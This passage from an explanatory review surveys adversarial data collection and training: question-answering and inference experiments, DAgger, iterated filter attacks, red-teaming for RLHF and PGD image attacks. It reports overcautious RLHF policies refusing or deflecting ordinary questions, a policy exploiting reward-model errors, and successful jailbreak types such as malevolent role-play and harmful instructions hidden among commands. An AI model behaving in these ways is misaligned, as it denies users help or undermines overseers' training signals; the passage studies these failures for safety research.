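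Each set had about 11,300 questions. Three more sets, of about 14,600 questions each, did the same for ELECTRA. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set ten times and scored them by exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the correct one.

Adversarial training data helped on adversarial tests, even those from a different project. On the questions that Bartolo and colleagues had collected against RoBERTa, BERT and BiDAF, RoBERTa did better after training on the fooling set than after training on the standard set. Kaushik and colleagues report gains of 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 points respectively, although the scores in their results table imply 10.2 rather than 9.3. ELECTRA, however, gained nothing on these tests from training on questions written to fool it.

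On nine of 12 question-answering datasets from other sources, BERT did significantly better when trained on standard questions than when trained on adversarial ones. The gap was more than ten points on six. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it scored 35.1% after training on standard questions and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled a model.

Averaging the published scores over all 12 datasets gives a rough picture. The second and fourth columns of figures are for models that also trained on the original 23,100 questions, which BERT and ELECTRA had learned from before anyone tried to fool them.

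| New training questions | BERT, new only | BERT, new plus original | RoBERTa, new only | RoBERTa, new plus original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.2 | – | 46.6 |
| Fooling | 23.4 | 29.3 | 38.0 | 42.2 |
| All attempts | 30.2 | 33.6 | 42.6 | 47.0 |
| Standard | 33.2 | 35.4 | 43.9 | 47.7 |

Training on the standard set gives the best score in every column. Mixing in the original data brings "all attempts" within two points of it, but the fooling set stays well behind. For RoBERTa, adding 11,300 fooling questions to the original data lowered the average from 46.6% to 42.2%. Bartolo and colleagues had avoided a loss by mixing, but they used almost nine ordinary questions for each adversarial one and tested on questions from the same source as the ordinary ones. Here the ratio was only two to one, and the test questions came from other sources.

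The difference between the two adversarial sets is perhaps the most useful result for someone collecting data. Both sets came from the same writers and passages, but models usually did better on the outside datasets and the earlier adversarial tests after training on questions chosen regardless of whether they fooled the model. Training on the fooling set did not help BERT much even on new questions that had fooled BERT. It answered 34.4% of these correctly, compared with 33.6% after training on the standard set and 37.7% after training on "all attempts". Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

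The reversal described above could explain this, since "all attempts" also includes questions on which BERT's habits gave the right answer. Bad questions are another possible cause. One writer broke the instructions by asking for the number "one digit less than the largest number in the passage". The checkers removed most such questions, but some remained, and an odd question is more likely to end up in the fooling set than in the other two.

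Nie and colleagues had reported the opposite, that examples which fooled the model were much more valuable than the rest. But two other people had confirmed the labels of those examples, while nobody had checked the labels of the rest. Their comparison therefore cannot show whether the examples helped because they fooled the model or because their labels were correct.

Trying to fool a model also changed what the writers asked about. Among 1,130 held-out questions from each set, 148 of the standard questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those written to fool the model. For "who", the counts were 220 and 159. The writers probably asked for fewer dates and names because BERT was good at finding them.

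Bowman and Dahl (2021) had warned in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a dataset of one model's failures can leave out skills that the task needs but the model already has. They were writing about test sets, where the omission makes a score misleading. In a training set, it means that a new model gets little practice at those skills. Kaushik and colleagues trained new models from the general pretrained versions, so a model trained only on questions that had fooled BERT did not inherit what the fooled BERT had learned about dates.

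The main exception among the 12 datasets was DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic. RoBERTa scored 34.1% on it after training on all attempts to fool ELECTRA and 27.5% after training on the matching standard set. With the BERT sets, the figures were 38.1% and 24.4%. People trying to fool BERT may have written more numerical questions. In samples of 100, Kaushik and colleagues found 18 such questions among all attempts, 11 among those that fooled BERT, and seven in the standard set. But the ELECTRA samples showed no such difference, so practice with numerical questions can't be the whole explanation. DROP is itself adversarial, so it is closer to the earlier adversarial tests than to the other 11 datasets.

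### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round of collection, with models that never changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) argued in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* that the benefits require many rounds. A writer facing a fixed model can repeat any trick that works. If the researchers retrain the model after every round, old tricks stop working and the writer has to find new ones. Over time, the examples should cover most of what the task requires.

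Running 20 rounds on a full-sized dataset would have been too expensive, so they shrank the task. They used just ten passages, taken from old books of science, biography, history and fiction, and asked people to write sentences that did or did not follow from them. Three separate groups worked in parallel:

- The first group had no model.
- The second tried to fool a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout.
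- The third tried to fool a model that started out identical but was retrained after each round on everything the group had written so far.

Each group wrote 11,000 sentences, 550 per round. At least three other people then labelled each sentence, and the researchers dropped it if too few of them agreed. This left 7,684 sentences from the first group, 7,102 from the second and 6,911 from the third. The training sets included sentences that had failed to fool the model.

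For the test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 new sentences about the same ten passages without using a model. Three of the eight were running the study and wrote 680 of the sentences. The research team removed 21 sentences that crowdworkers could not label reliably, then used the rest to compare RoBERTa models trained on each group's data up to each round.

The model trained on ordinary data was more accurate for the first four rounds, but it soon levelled off while the models trained on adversarial data kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the model trained on ordinary data. The model trained on the fixed-model group's data scored between these two, and all three differences were statistically significant. People scored 93.2%.

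The adversarial sets were smaller, so extra labels cannot explain the result. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much, but Wallace and colleagues argue that it was still better value because further ordinary examples added very little by the later rounds.

They also cut the three sets to the same size and measured how the sets differed. In the table, similarity is how closely each sentence matches the most similar other sentence in its set, so a lower figure means more variety.

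| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to closest other sentence | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy from the sentence alone | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share that follow, among sentences sharing over 90% of their words with the passage | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

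The last two rows measure shortcuts, and the balance of labels slightly affects how they compare. In the first group's set, 58.5% of sentences did not follow from the passage, so a model could score 58.5% by always giving that answer. In the third group's set, it could score 54.6% that way. Seeing the sentence alone added about 17 points to these scores in the first group's ordinary data and 15 in the third group's data from the updated model, so that shortcut hardly weakened.

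The word-overlap shortcut almost disappeared. In the ordinary data, 41.5% of all sentences followed from the passage, but 54.2% of those with high overlap did, so overlap was a useful clue. In the data collected with the updated model, the figures were 45.4% and 47.3%.

The adversarial data had removed the word-overlap shortcut from the training set, but training on it did not make the model measurably better at a test of the same shortcut on new material. Wallace and colleagues ran their final models on that test, HANS, which is designed to detect models that label a sentence as following from a passage because it reuses the passage's words. They also ran them on the "mismatched" part of MultiNLI, whose texts come from different kinds of source than MultiNLI's training data. On both tests, all three models performed about as well as each other and as the model they had started from.

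The method could still work despite this null result. The starting model had already trained on about 943,000 examples from SNLI and MultiNLI, plus a third dataset, so another 7,000 sentences about ten passages may have been too few to change its general behaviour. But the experiment provides no evidence for the part of premise 4 that concerns unfamiliar inputs.

### Why the results differ

The two experiments agree more than they appear to, since both Kaushik and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues found standard data better after one round. One difference in later rounds was the amount of data per passage. The BERT training sets in the first experiment had about three questions for each passage, while the second experiment ended with about 700 sentences for each. Three ordinary questions are unlikely to exhaust a passage, so another one will probably add something. After several hundred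 sentences, people without a model to fool seem to run out of new ideas, which would explain why the accuracy from ordinary data levelled off.

The fixed-model group also wrote for 20 rounds, and its data also beat ordinary data in the end, so part of the gain came without updating the model. Updating added a further improvement, perhaps because it led to more varied sentences. Sentences aimed at the fixed model used a wider range of words than ordinary ones but were slightly more similar to each other, as they would be if writers reused successful tricks. Only sentences aimed at the updated model were less similar to each other than ordinary ones.

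Wallace and colleagues also avoided the conditions that had hurt performance most in the earlier experiment. They kept the unsuccessful attempts to fool the model, much like the "all attempts" set, and they continued training a model that had already trained extensively on ordinary examples. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a training set made up entirely of examples that fooled the model. In Kaushik and colleagues' averages, such a set did worse in every comparison.

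The choice of test explains most of the remaining disagreement. The expert test was fair in one respect, since it was written using neither of the collection methods it compared. But its sentences were about the ten passages that every model had trained on, so it measured how thoroughly a model had learned a small, known area. The 12 datasets in the earlier experiment tested models on questions and texts from other sources, and training on adversarial data usually gave worse results there. HANS and mismatched MultiNLI are closer to that second kind of test, and 20 rounds made no difference to the results on either.

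For the household chatbot, this would be a reason to use adversarial writing on a subject where the developer already has plenty of ordinary examples and expects similar conversations after release. If the filter has hundreds of labelled replies about cleaning products, people trying to beat it may come up with cases that more logs would not contain. The experiments give much less reason to expect those cases to improve the filter on a subject nobody wrote about.

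The benefit may also depend on which model the writers try to fool. Wallace and colleagues trained a newer model, ALBERT, on their three final sets. It scored 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with the fixed-model data and 85.8% with the updated-model data. The order was the same as for RoBERTa, but the best set reduced errors by about 16% compared with ordinary data, rather than 26%. Data written to fool one model can therefore help its successor, though perhaps less. This is a milder form of the transfer problem in active learning. *Models in the Loop* (2021), published after both experiments, lists two objections to adversarial collection: this dependence on the chosen model and the lack of reliable gains on non-adversarial tests.

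All these experiments used tasks with short answers that another person could check against a passage. Nie and colleagues thought their method would extend to other classification tasks, but were less sure how to apply it when a model generates text.

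## Training a policy on its own failures

In the experiments with human writers, the models made mistakes often enough that a paid worker could find several in an hour. A deployed chatbot's most serious failures are much rarer. Premise 3 is that a random sample would miss them, so a developer has to search for them.

### What a random sample misses

Suppose the household chatbot gives a dangerous reply to one prompt in 100,000. By the formula for premise 3, a random sample needs about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of containing at least one such failure. For a failure with frequency p, the sample needs about 3/p prompts. Conversely, a developer who inspects n replies and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

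One person reading 300,000 replies at 30 seconds each would need 2,500 hours and would find about three failures. Those three would hardly affect training, because a model that got them all wrong would lose only 0.001% in average accuracy. Collecting a thousand failures this way would mean reading about 100 million replies.

How much a targeted search helps depends on where the failures are. The chatbot might always fail on a kind of prompt that makes up one in 100,000, or it might fail one time in a hundred on a kind that makes up one in 1,000. Both give the same overall failure rate. If a tester correctly suspects that the weak point is bedtime stories, the tester can write only requests for those. If the chatbot always fails on them, one prompt is enough. If it fails one time in a hundred, about 300 prompts give a 95% chance of a failure, while random sampling needs a thousand times as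 many. But if the weak point is advice about brakes, requests for bedtime stories won't reveal it.

The search also gives up something that the random sample provided, which is an estimate of how often the failure occurs. Let D(x) be the probability of prompt x in deployment and Q(x) the probability that the tester tries it, and let c(x) be 1 if the chatbot fails and 0 if it does not. The failure rate in deployment is then

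p = E_{x∼Q} [ c(x) · D(x) / Q(x) ],

so each failure has to count for less if the tester tried that kind of prompt more often than users do. For example, suppose stories make up one in 1,000 real prompts and half of a tester's 2,000 prompts, and the chatbot fails on ten of them. The raw failure rate is 0.5%. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, which brings the estimate back to one in 100,000.

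This correction requires knowing both probabilities, and the tester must have some chance of trying every kind of prompt that can cause a failure. A person inventing attacks meets neither condition. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a large red-teaming effort at Anthropic, an AI company, in which crowdworkers deliberately attacked language models to find their failures. The crowdworkers considered about 35% of their attacks successful, but nobody can convert that figure into a failure rate for ordinary conversations.

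### Errors that compound

Robotics offers a separate reason to train a policy on its own failures. When a policy acts many times in a row, each action affects its later inputs, so one mistake can lead it into situations missing from its training data.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analysed this problem for policies that learn by copying an expert. In one of its examples, a racing game, the expert driver keeps the kart on the track, so recordings of good laps show little of what to do when it is about to fall off. A policy trained on those recordings steers slightly wrong and reaches the edge, where it has little to copy.

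The cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task takes T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the total cost to expect from policy π. On the states that the expert π\* visits, π chooses a different action with probability ε. In the worst case, a first mistake at step t makes everything go wrong until the end, which costs up to T − t + 1. Multiplying this by ε and adding it up over all the steps gives about T²ε/2. The bound that Ross and colleagues use is

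J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε,

and they point to tasks where the cost really does grow at this rate. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows 10 units of extra cost. Doubling the length of the task raises it to 40.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It first trains a policy on recordings of the expert. This policy then performs the task, and the expert gives the correct action for each state the policy reaches. A new policy trains on the old and new data, and the process repeats. Finally, the developer keeps whichever policy does best on a validation test.

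The benefit comes from measuring ε on the states that the policy itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε,

which grows in proportion to T as long as u stays fixed. If u is 3, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.3, and doubling the task's length raises it to 0.6. Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger finds a policy close to this bound after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. In their guarantee, ε is the error of the best single policy on all the states visited during training, and there is a further constant term.

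The proof needs several assumptions that are doubtful for a chatbot:

- The expert can give the right action in any state. A driver can always say which way to steer, but labelers may not know what a chatbot should say halfway through a conversation that has already gone wrong.
- Mistakes are recoverable. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.
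- Some policy in the class does well on all the states collected. Otherwise ε stays large however many rounds there are.
- The learning algorithm has "no regret", meaning that its average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Ross and colleagues obtain this for strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point. The losses of neural networks generally do not have this property.

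DAgger worked well in experiments with simple linear models. In the racing game, a policy trained only to copy the expert did not improve with more data, because most of the recorded laps were nearly the same. DAgger collected one lap per round, about 1,000 data points, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the policy that copied the expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from further away, so its recordings never showed how to get free. When DAgger's policies eventually got stuck during training, they were given the correct action and learned to escape.

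The gain was much smaller on handwriting, where the model read each word letter by letter and used its last guess to help with the next. Training on the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. Ignoring the previous letter gave 82%. An earlier mistake affects only a small part of the next input, so DAgger has less to correct.

DAgger collects states from the learner's own runs without selecting the hardest ones, whereas ordinary imitation learning uses states from the expert's runs. The equivalent for a chatbot is to label the current model's conversations, since an older model's may be quite different. The theory supports refreshing the data after each round of training, whether the prompts are hostile or ordinary, but it gives no special reason to prefer hostile ones.

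### Three rounds against a filter

People who write hostile prompts adapt to the model, so a similar loop can be run with attackers. The attackers target the current model, and labelers mark or rank its replies. The developer uses the labels to update a filter or reward model, retrains the policy if there is one, and gives the attackers the new version.

Dinan and colleagues ran the loop on their filter for offensive messages. The effect of each round is easier to see here because there was no policy to retrain. Workers scored a point by getting an offensive message past the filter, with five points available and two tries at each. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original filter and the latest one. Each round produced 1,000 successful attacks. The researchers then trained the next filter on all the attacks so far, safe messages, and the original Wikipedia comments.

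The average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third, so the filter became much harder for these workers to beat. The next table gives F1 scores on held-out attacks from each round.

| Attacks from | Filter trained on ordinary messages | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Round 2 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
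| Round 3 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |

The zeros are again by design. After each repair, the filter caught many held-out attacks of the kind that had beaten the previous version. As the attacks became more subtle, ordinary offensive messages became a worse substitute for them in training.

The filter from round 1 scored 32.1 on the round 3 attacks, all of which had got past its successor. Workers in round 3 did not have to beat the older filter, so its score was not fixed at zero, and it evidently caught some messages that the newer one missed. Retraining on new failures can therefore undo some of what earlier training achieved, even when the old examples stay in the training set.

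In a fourth round, workers saw part of a conversation and had to continue it with something offensive. Their average score against the best filter rose again to 2.89. The remaining failures had become harder to find with single messages, but were easy to find again with conversations. The first three rounds contained only single messages, so they had not required the filter to use context. A message that encourages someone to go ahead, for example, is harmless on its own but terrible as a reply to a person asking whether to hurt themselves.

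The repairs also made the filter less precise on ordinary data. After three adversarial rounds, the share of offensive comments it caught in the original Wikipedia data rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but the share of its blocked comments that were offensive fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. The filter trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages kept both figures at about 82%. Adversarial training had made the filter more likely to block comments in general, so it caught more attacks but also blocked more harmless comments.

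### How red-team data entered RLHF

Dinan and colleagues suggested applying their method to models that generate text. Anthropic did something close to this in 2022, using people's attacks to train the reward model in RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the training, while Ganguli and colleagues focus on the attacks.

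Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes. In each attack, a worker chose a topic and tried to get the model to say something harmful in conversation. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that reply. Every choice became a labelled comparison. The researchers trained the reward model on comparisons from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters and a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Workers made 17,739 of their attacks on that model.

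The researchers used the reward model for both RLHF and rejection sampling. Rejection sampling generates 16 replies and shows only the two that score as least harmful, so it filters a policy's outputs without changing the policy. Workers then attacked the RLHF version, the rejection sampling version, the prompted model and a plain language model, without knowing which one they were talking to.

By the reward model's scores, the RLHF policies became harder to attack as they got larger, while the plain and prompted models did not. Rejection sampling scored best overall, although RLHF matched it at the largest size. Both defences use the reward model to choose or train the replies, so these scores aren't independent evidence. The workers' own ratings are a better check. Rejection sampling also did best on those, but they showed no clear trend with model size. Ganguli and colleagues thought that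 rejection sampling's replies tended to be harmless because they were evasive.

The prompt asking for harmless behaviour had worked well in earlier tests with a fixed list of inputs, but the prompted model did no better than the plain one against people who could change tactics. This result supports testing with live attackers.

Bai and colleagues found that policies trained only to be helpful were far easier to attack than those trained to be both helpful and harmless, so the red-team data did improve behaviour under attack. But the helpful-only policies had no training about harm at all. The case for worst-case data depends on whether 42,000 comparisons from hostile conversations work better than 42,000 about harm that turned up in ordinary use, which this result does not show.

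The loop was also incomplete for harmful behaviour. Bai and colleagues collected data in three stages, each using newer models than the last.

| Models that wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF policies, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

About 95% of the red-team comparisons came from the initial model. The weekly updates, the closest match to DAgger, added only conversations in which workers asked for help.

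To test those updates fairly, Bai and colleagues trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons from the initial model and another using the same number drawn equally from all three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. This is good evidence for collecting data from the current policy, but not for collecting worst-case data, because both policies trained only on helpfulness and the new data was meant to teach the reward model to distinguish good replies from very good ones.

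Another experiment by Bai and colleagues shows why a reward model needs fresh data. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy to score well on the first model and checked it with the second. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's were higher. The policy had started to exploit the first model's mistakes, and so was finding failure examples for that model without any human attacker.

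### What the comparisons failed to teach

Earlier in the project, many of the RLHF policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness. A policy can score well on most hostile prompts by refusing, which is easier to learn than being helpful. The researchers partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Dinan and colleagues' filter had a similar problem, which suggests that excessive caution is a general risk of training on attacks.

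Workers made this worse by always continuing with the more harmful of two replies. This was a good way to explore how badly the model could behave, but after the first turn, the data mostly showed conversations that were already going wrong, with few examples of how to handle them well. As a result, the policy learned what to avoid but not what to do. In DAgger, by contrast, an expert supplies the right action for every state. Bai and colleagues recommended that others collect data in which workers pick the better reply. They hoped a model could then learn to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation".

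The labels were uncertain as well. Three reviewers rated the success of 1,000 of Ganguli and colleagues' attacks. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the original attacker was 0.32 for ratings from 0 to 4 and 0.49 for yes-or-no ratings. Crowdworkers also lacked the expertise to judge some of the worst cases. A crowdworker who asks for instructions to build a bomb usually can't tell whether the answer would work. These failures are among those that matter most for premise 3, and a developer may need chemists or weapons experts to label them.

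Coverage was also uneven. Roughly 50 people made about 80% of the attacks, and some used templates, such as asking for an insult for some group that began with a given letter. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on Python. In informal tests, the researchers found a successful attack that was missing from the dataset, in which the user asks the model to play a malevolent character. The dataset reflected what a few dozen workers thought of, whereas a random sample of prompts would at least have reflected what users ask.

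Repeating the attacks on newer policies can fill some of these gaps. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), researchers added new red-team prompts before the second and third rounds of training. The successful attacks included role-play, harmful instructions hidden among several commands, and requests for the positive side of something harmful. The researchers attributed these to the models' general tendency to follow instructions. In a fourth type, the model criticised a harmful request but answered it anyway, which they saw as an intermediate stage in training a model to be both helpful and harmless. Attacks on the original model might never have produced this failure, which is a reason to attack each new policy.

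### Whether the search can ever finish

In 2018, a year before Dinan and colleagues' experiment, Paul Christiano made a more ambitious case for adversarial training, in which a trained adversary searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe. If the adversary eventually finds no more of these inputs, the developer can hope that none remain.

Christiano did not expect this to eliminate every error. He distinguished benign failures, in which a system meets something new and handles it badly, from malign ones, in which it remains competent but pursues a goal nobody intended. He thought malign failures were less likely and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case. Attackers in the 2022 projects mostly looked for harmful replies, whatever caused them, so the projects don't directly test his narrower hope about malign failures.

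He raised the main objection himself. However hard a developer tests, testing will probably miss some failures. Suppose it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. A developer who looks for them one after another will find 23 in a year, and a thousand years of searching would find only ten more. But the world is far more varied than any training procedure, and if a month of deployment covers as much as a thousand years of the developer's searching, it will expose those ten failures.

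How bad this is depends on the stakes. Suppose each failure in the sequence is also half as common in ordinary use as the one before it. If each repair holds and causes no new failures, fixing the first 23 would remove all but about one in eight million of the failures users would otherwise meet. That would be an enormous success for a low-stakes product, but much less reassuring if a single remaining failure could be catastrophic or if attackers were deliberately searching for the rare ones.

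Go is a useful test of whether the search runs out of failures, because its rules are fixed and settle who won. Earlier researchers had found simple strategies that beat KataGo, a program that normally plays far better than any human. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different network architecture. Some protected against known attacks, but none withstood new attacks that adapted to the defence. A chatbot's developer faces a much larger space of inputs and has no scoring rule that settles every case.

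This does not prove that the number of remaining failures is always large, and Christiano suggested several ways to make the adversary's job easier. Some would give it more help:

- Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could point to likely failures.
- AI assistance could make the adversary itself more capable.
- Developers could change the form of the system's inputs so that the adversary can imitate them more convincingly.

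Other proposals would let the adversary succeed without finding a complete input. It could win by making the model reason in a way that looked likely to cause a catastrophe under other conditions, or by altering some of the model's internal computation. Such changes need limits, because an adversary with full control of the computation could make any model fail. Christiano also proposed combining the search with verification, which tries to prove that no input can cause a given failure. The essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* pursues this general direction. Ziegler and colleagues gave human attackers a software tool to help them find failures in the team's injury filter.

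One commenter on Christiano's proposal doubted that it could provide a guarantee, because a developer has to find every way the system could fail, and missing even one could lead to a catastrophe. With enough help, an adversary might find them all, but the developer would still need a strong argument that it had. For a random sample, the 3/n rule gives a limited argument of that kind. There is no comparable rule for a targeted search that finds no failures, because the result depends on how good the searcher was.

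Christiano also saw a danger in training on whatever interpretability tools reveal. Over many rounds, this could remove the failures that people can understand and leave the ones they can't. The same could happen with any searcher that consistently misses some kinds of failure, since training would remove only the failures it finds. He thought that unless developers had great confidence in their methods, they should treat the discovery of a potential catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project, rather than add the example to the training set and continue as usual.

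## Adversarial training in image recognition

A search for failures gives a much stronger result when the developer can state exactly which inputs it has to cover. Researchers in image recognition can do this by limiting the search to small changes in the numbers that record each pixel's brightness and colour. Such changes often alter an ordinary classifier's answer without changing the correct label. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) described the version of adversarial training that later work usually treats as the baseline.

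### A worst case inside an average

Their training objective is

min_θ E_{(x,y)∼D} [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is a picture and y its correct label, drawn together from a population D. θ is the network's adjustable numbers, and L is the penalty for its answer. δ is a change to the picture, and S, the perturbation set, contains every change an attacker may make. The inner maximum is the penalty under the most damaging allowed change. The outer minimum is the smallest average of that penalty, over pictures, that adjusting θ can achieve.

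Adversarial training takes the worst-case loss over changes to each picture, then averages those losses across pictures. The average can therefore be low even if the model fails on rare or unfamiliar pictures.

Mądry and colleagues mainly used the ℓ∞ ball, the set of changes to an image that alter no pixel value by more than a limit ε. CIFAR-10 pictures have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Their limit was 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

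### Searching with projected gradient descent

Nobody can try every change in S, so Mądry and colleagues searched with an algorithm called projected gradient descent:

1. Start from a random point in the perturbation set around the picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. Its sign at each value shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
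4. If any value is now more than ε from where it was in the original picture, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then train the network on the result with the original label.

In symbols, each pass through steps 2 to 4 is

x_{t+1} = Π_{x+S} ( x_t + α · sgn(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) ),

where sgn takes the sign of each entry and Π is the projection.

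Suppose a picture has only two values, x₁ and x₂, and a linear classifier gives it the score 2x₁ − x₂. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". The loss on a picture of a cat is ln(1 + e^(−score)). One such picture has the values (0.5, 0.6). In this example, ε is 0.2, α is 0.15, and the search starts at the picture itself to keep the numbers simple.

| Step | Before projection | After projection | Score | Loss |
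|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.50, 0.60) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 1 | (0.35, 0.75) | (0.35, 0.75) | −0.05 | 0.72 |
| 2 | (0.20, 0.90) | (0.30, 0.80) | −0.20 | 0.80 |

The classifier is wrong after one step, and from step 2 on the search stays where it is. For a linear classifier, this point is the worst in the set, because the lowest possible score is 0.4 − 0.2 × (2 + 1) = −0.2.

Training on the point (0.30, 0.80) as a cat, with a learning rate of 1, changes the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.16, −0.56). The lowest score in the set is then about 0.20, so the classifier classifies every allowed version of the picture correctly. The same training step on the unaltered picture would have raised the lowest score only to about 0.05.

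### Why the worst point covers the rest

The reason for training on the worst point is that no other point in the set can have a higher loss:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≤ max_{δ′∈S} L(θ, x + δ′, y) for every δ in S.

With the usual loss, a value below ln 2, or about 0.69, means the network gives the correct label more than half of the probability. If the maximum loss over S is below 0.69, no allowed change to that picture can fool the network. Ziegler and colleagues wanted attacks that cover the space of catastrophic inputs, and here checking the single point with the highest loss is enough to cover all of S.

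Random changes are a very poor substitute for worst-case ones. Suppose a linear classifier puts weights of equal size on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture. An attacker who changes each value by ε can make all 3,072 changes push the score the same way. If each value instead goes up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical effect on the score is √3072, or about 55, times smaller. A developer could test a huge number of random changes without seeing the failure that an attacker using the gradient finds in a few steps.

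The argument depends on the search finding the maximum, though, and a weak search can be useless. Mądry and colleagues trained the same large network on CIFAR-10 in three ways, using ordinary pictures, a low-compute attack that takes a single large step, and projected gradient descent. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | One-step attack | Projected gradient descent |
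|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| One-step attack | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Projected gradient descent | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The network trained on the one-step attack resisted that attack almost every time but had no resistance to a stronger one. Anyone who tested it only with the attack used in training would have wrongly concluded that it was robust.

Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that their search was good enough. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured, but did not prove, that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) show in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding the true worst case is NP-hard for networks built from the most common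 type of unit, so no efficient method is likely to exist.

Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst possible attack, and a more thorough search for inputs that fool the network usually lowers the measured figure. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.0% to 45.8% when the attack took 20 steps instead of seven. On MNIST it fell from 93.2% to 89.3% with more steps and 20 restarts. These were the strongest attacks they tried against the two networks. They wrote that secure neural networks seemed "within reach".

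Progress on CIFAR-10 since then has been slower than that suggests. RobustBench, a public benchmark, tests classifiers at the same ε with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. Its documentation lists a score of 59.53% for a 2019 model trained partly on unlabelled pictures. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page, which tracks a few of the benchmark's results, lists 71.1% for a larger model from 2023, so the best score to date is at least that high. Results for the plain 2017 method have hardly changed. When Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) reran it for *Generalist++*, it scored 44.4% with a small network and 46.1% with a larger one.

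### New pictures under the same attack

Even when the attack stays the same, what the network learns on its training pictures may not carry over to new ones. In the 2017 results, the large CIFAR-10 network had an average loss of only 0.0218 on its attacked training pictures after adversarial training. A wrong answer means a loss of at least 0.69, so the network misclassified at most about 3% of those pictures. The same seven-step attack succeeded on half of the test pictures.

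Making the network ten times wider almost eliminated its training loss under attack, which had been 1.11, but accuracy on attacked test pictures rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that the amount of data alone can cause such a gap. In a simple version of their main model, a picture has d values, each of which is +1 or −1, depending on the class, plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The learner flips the signs of all pictures from one class, averages the n training pictures, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

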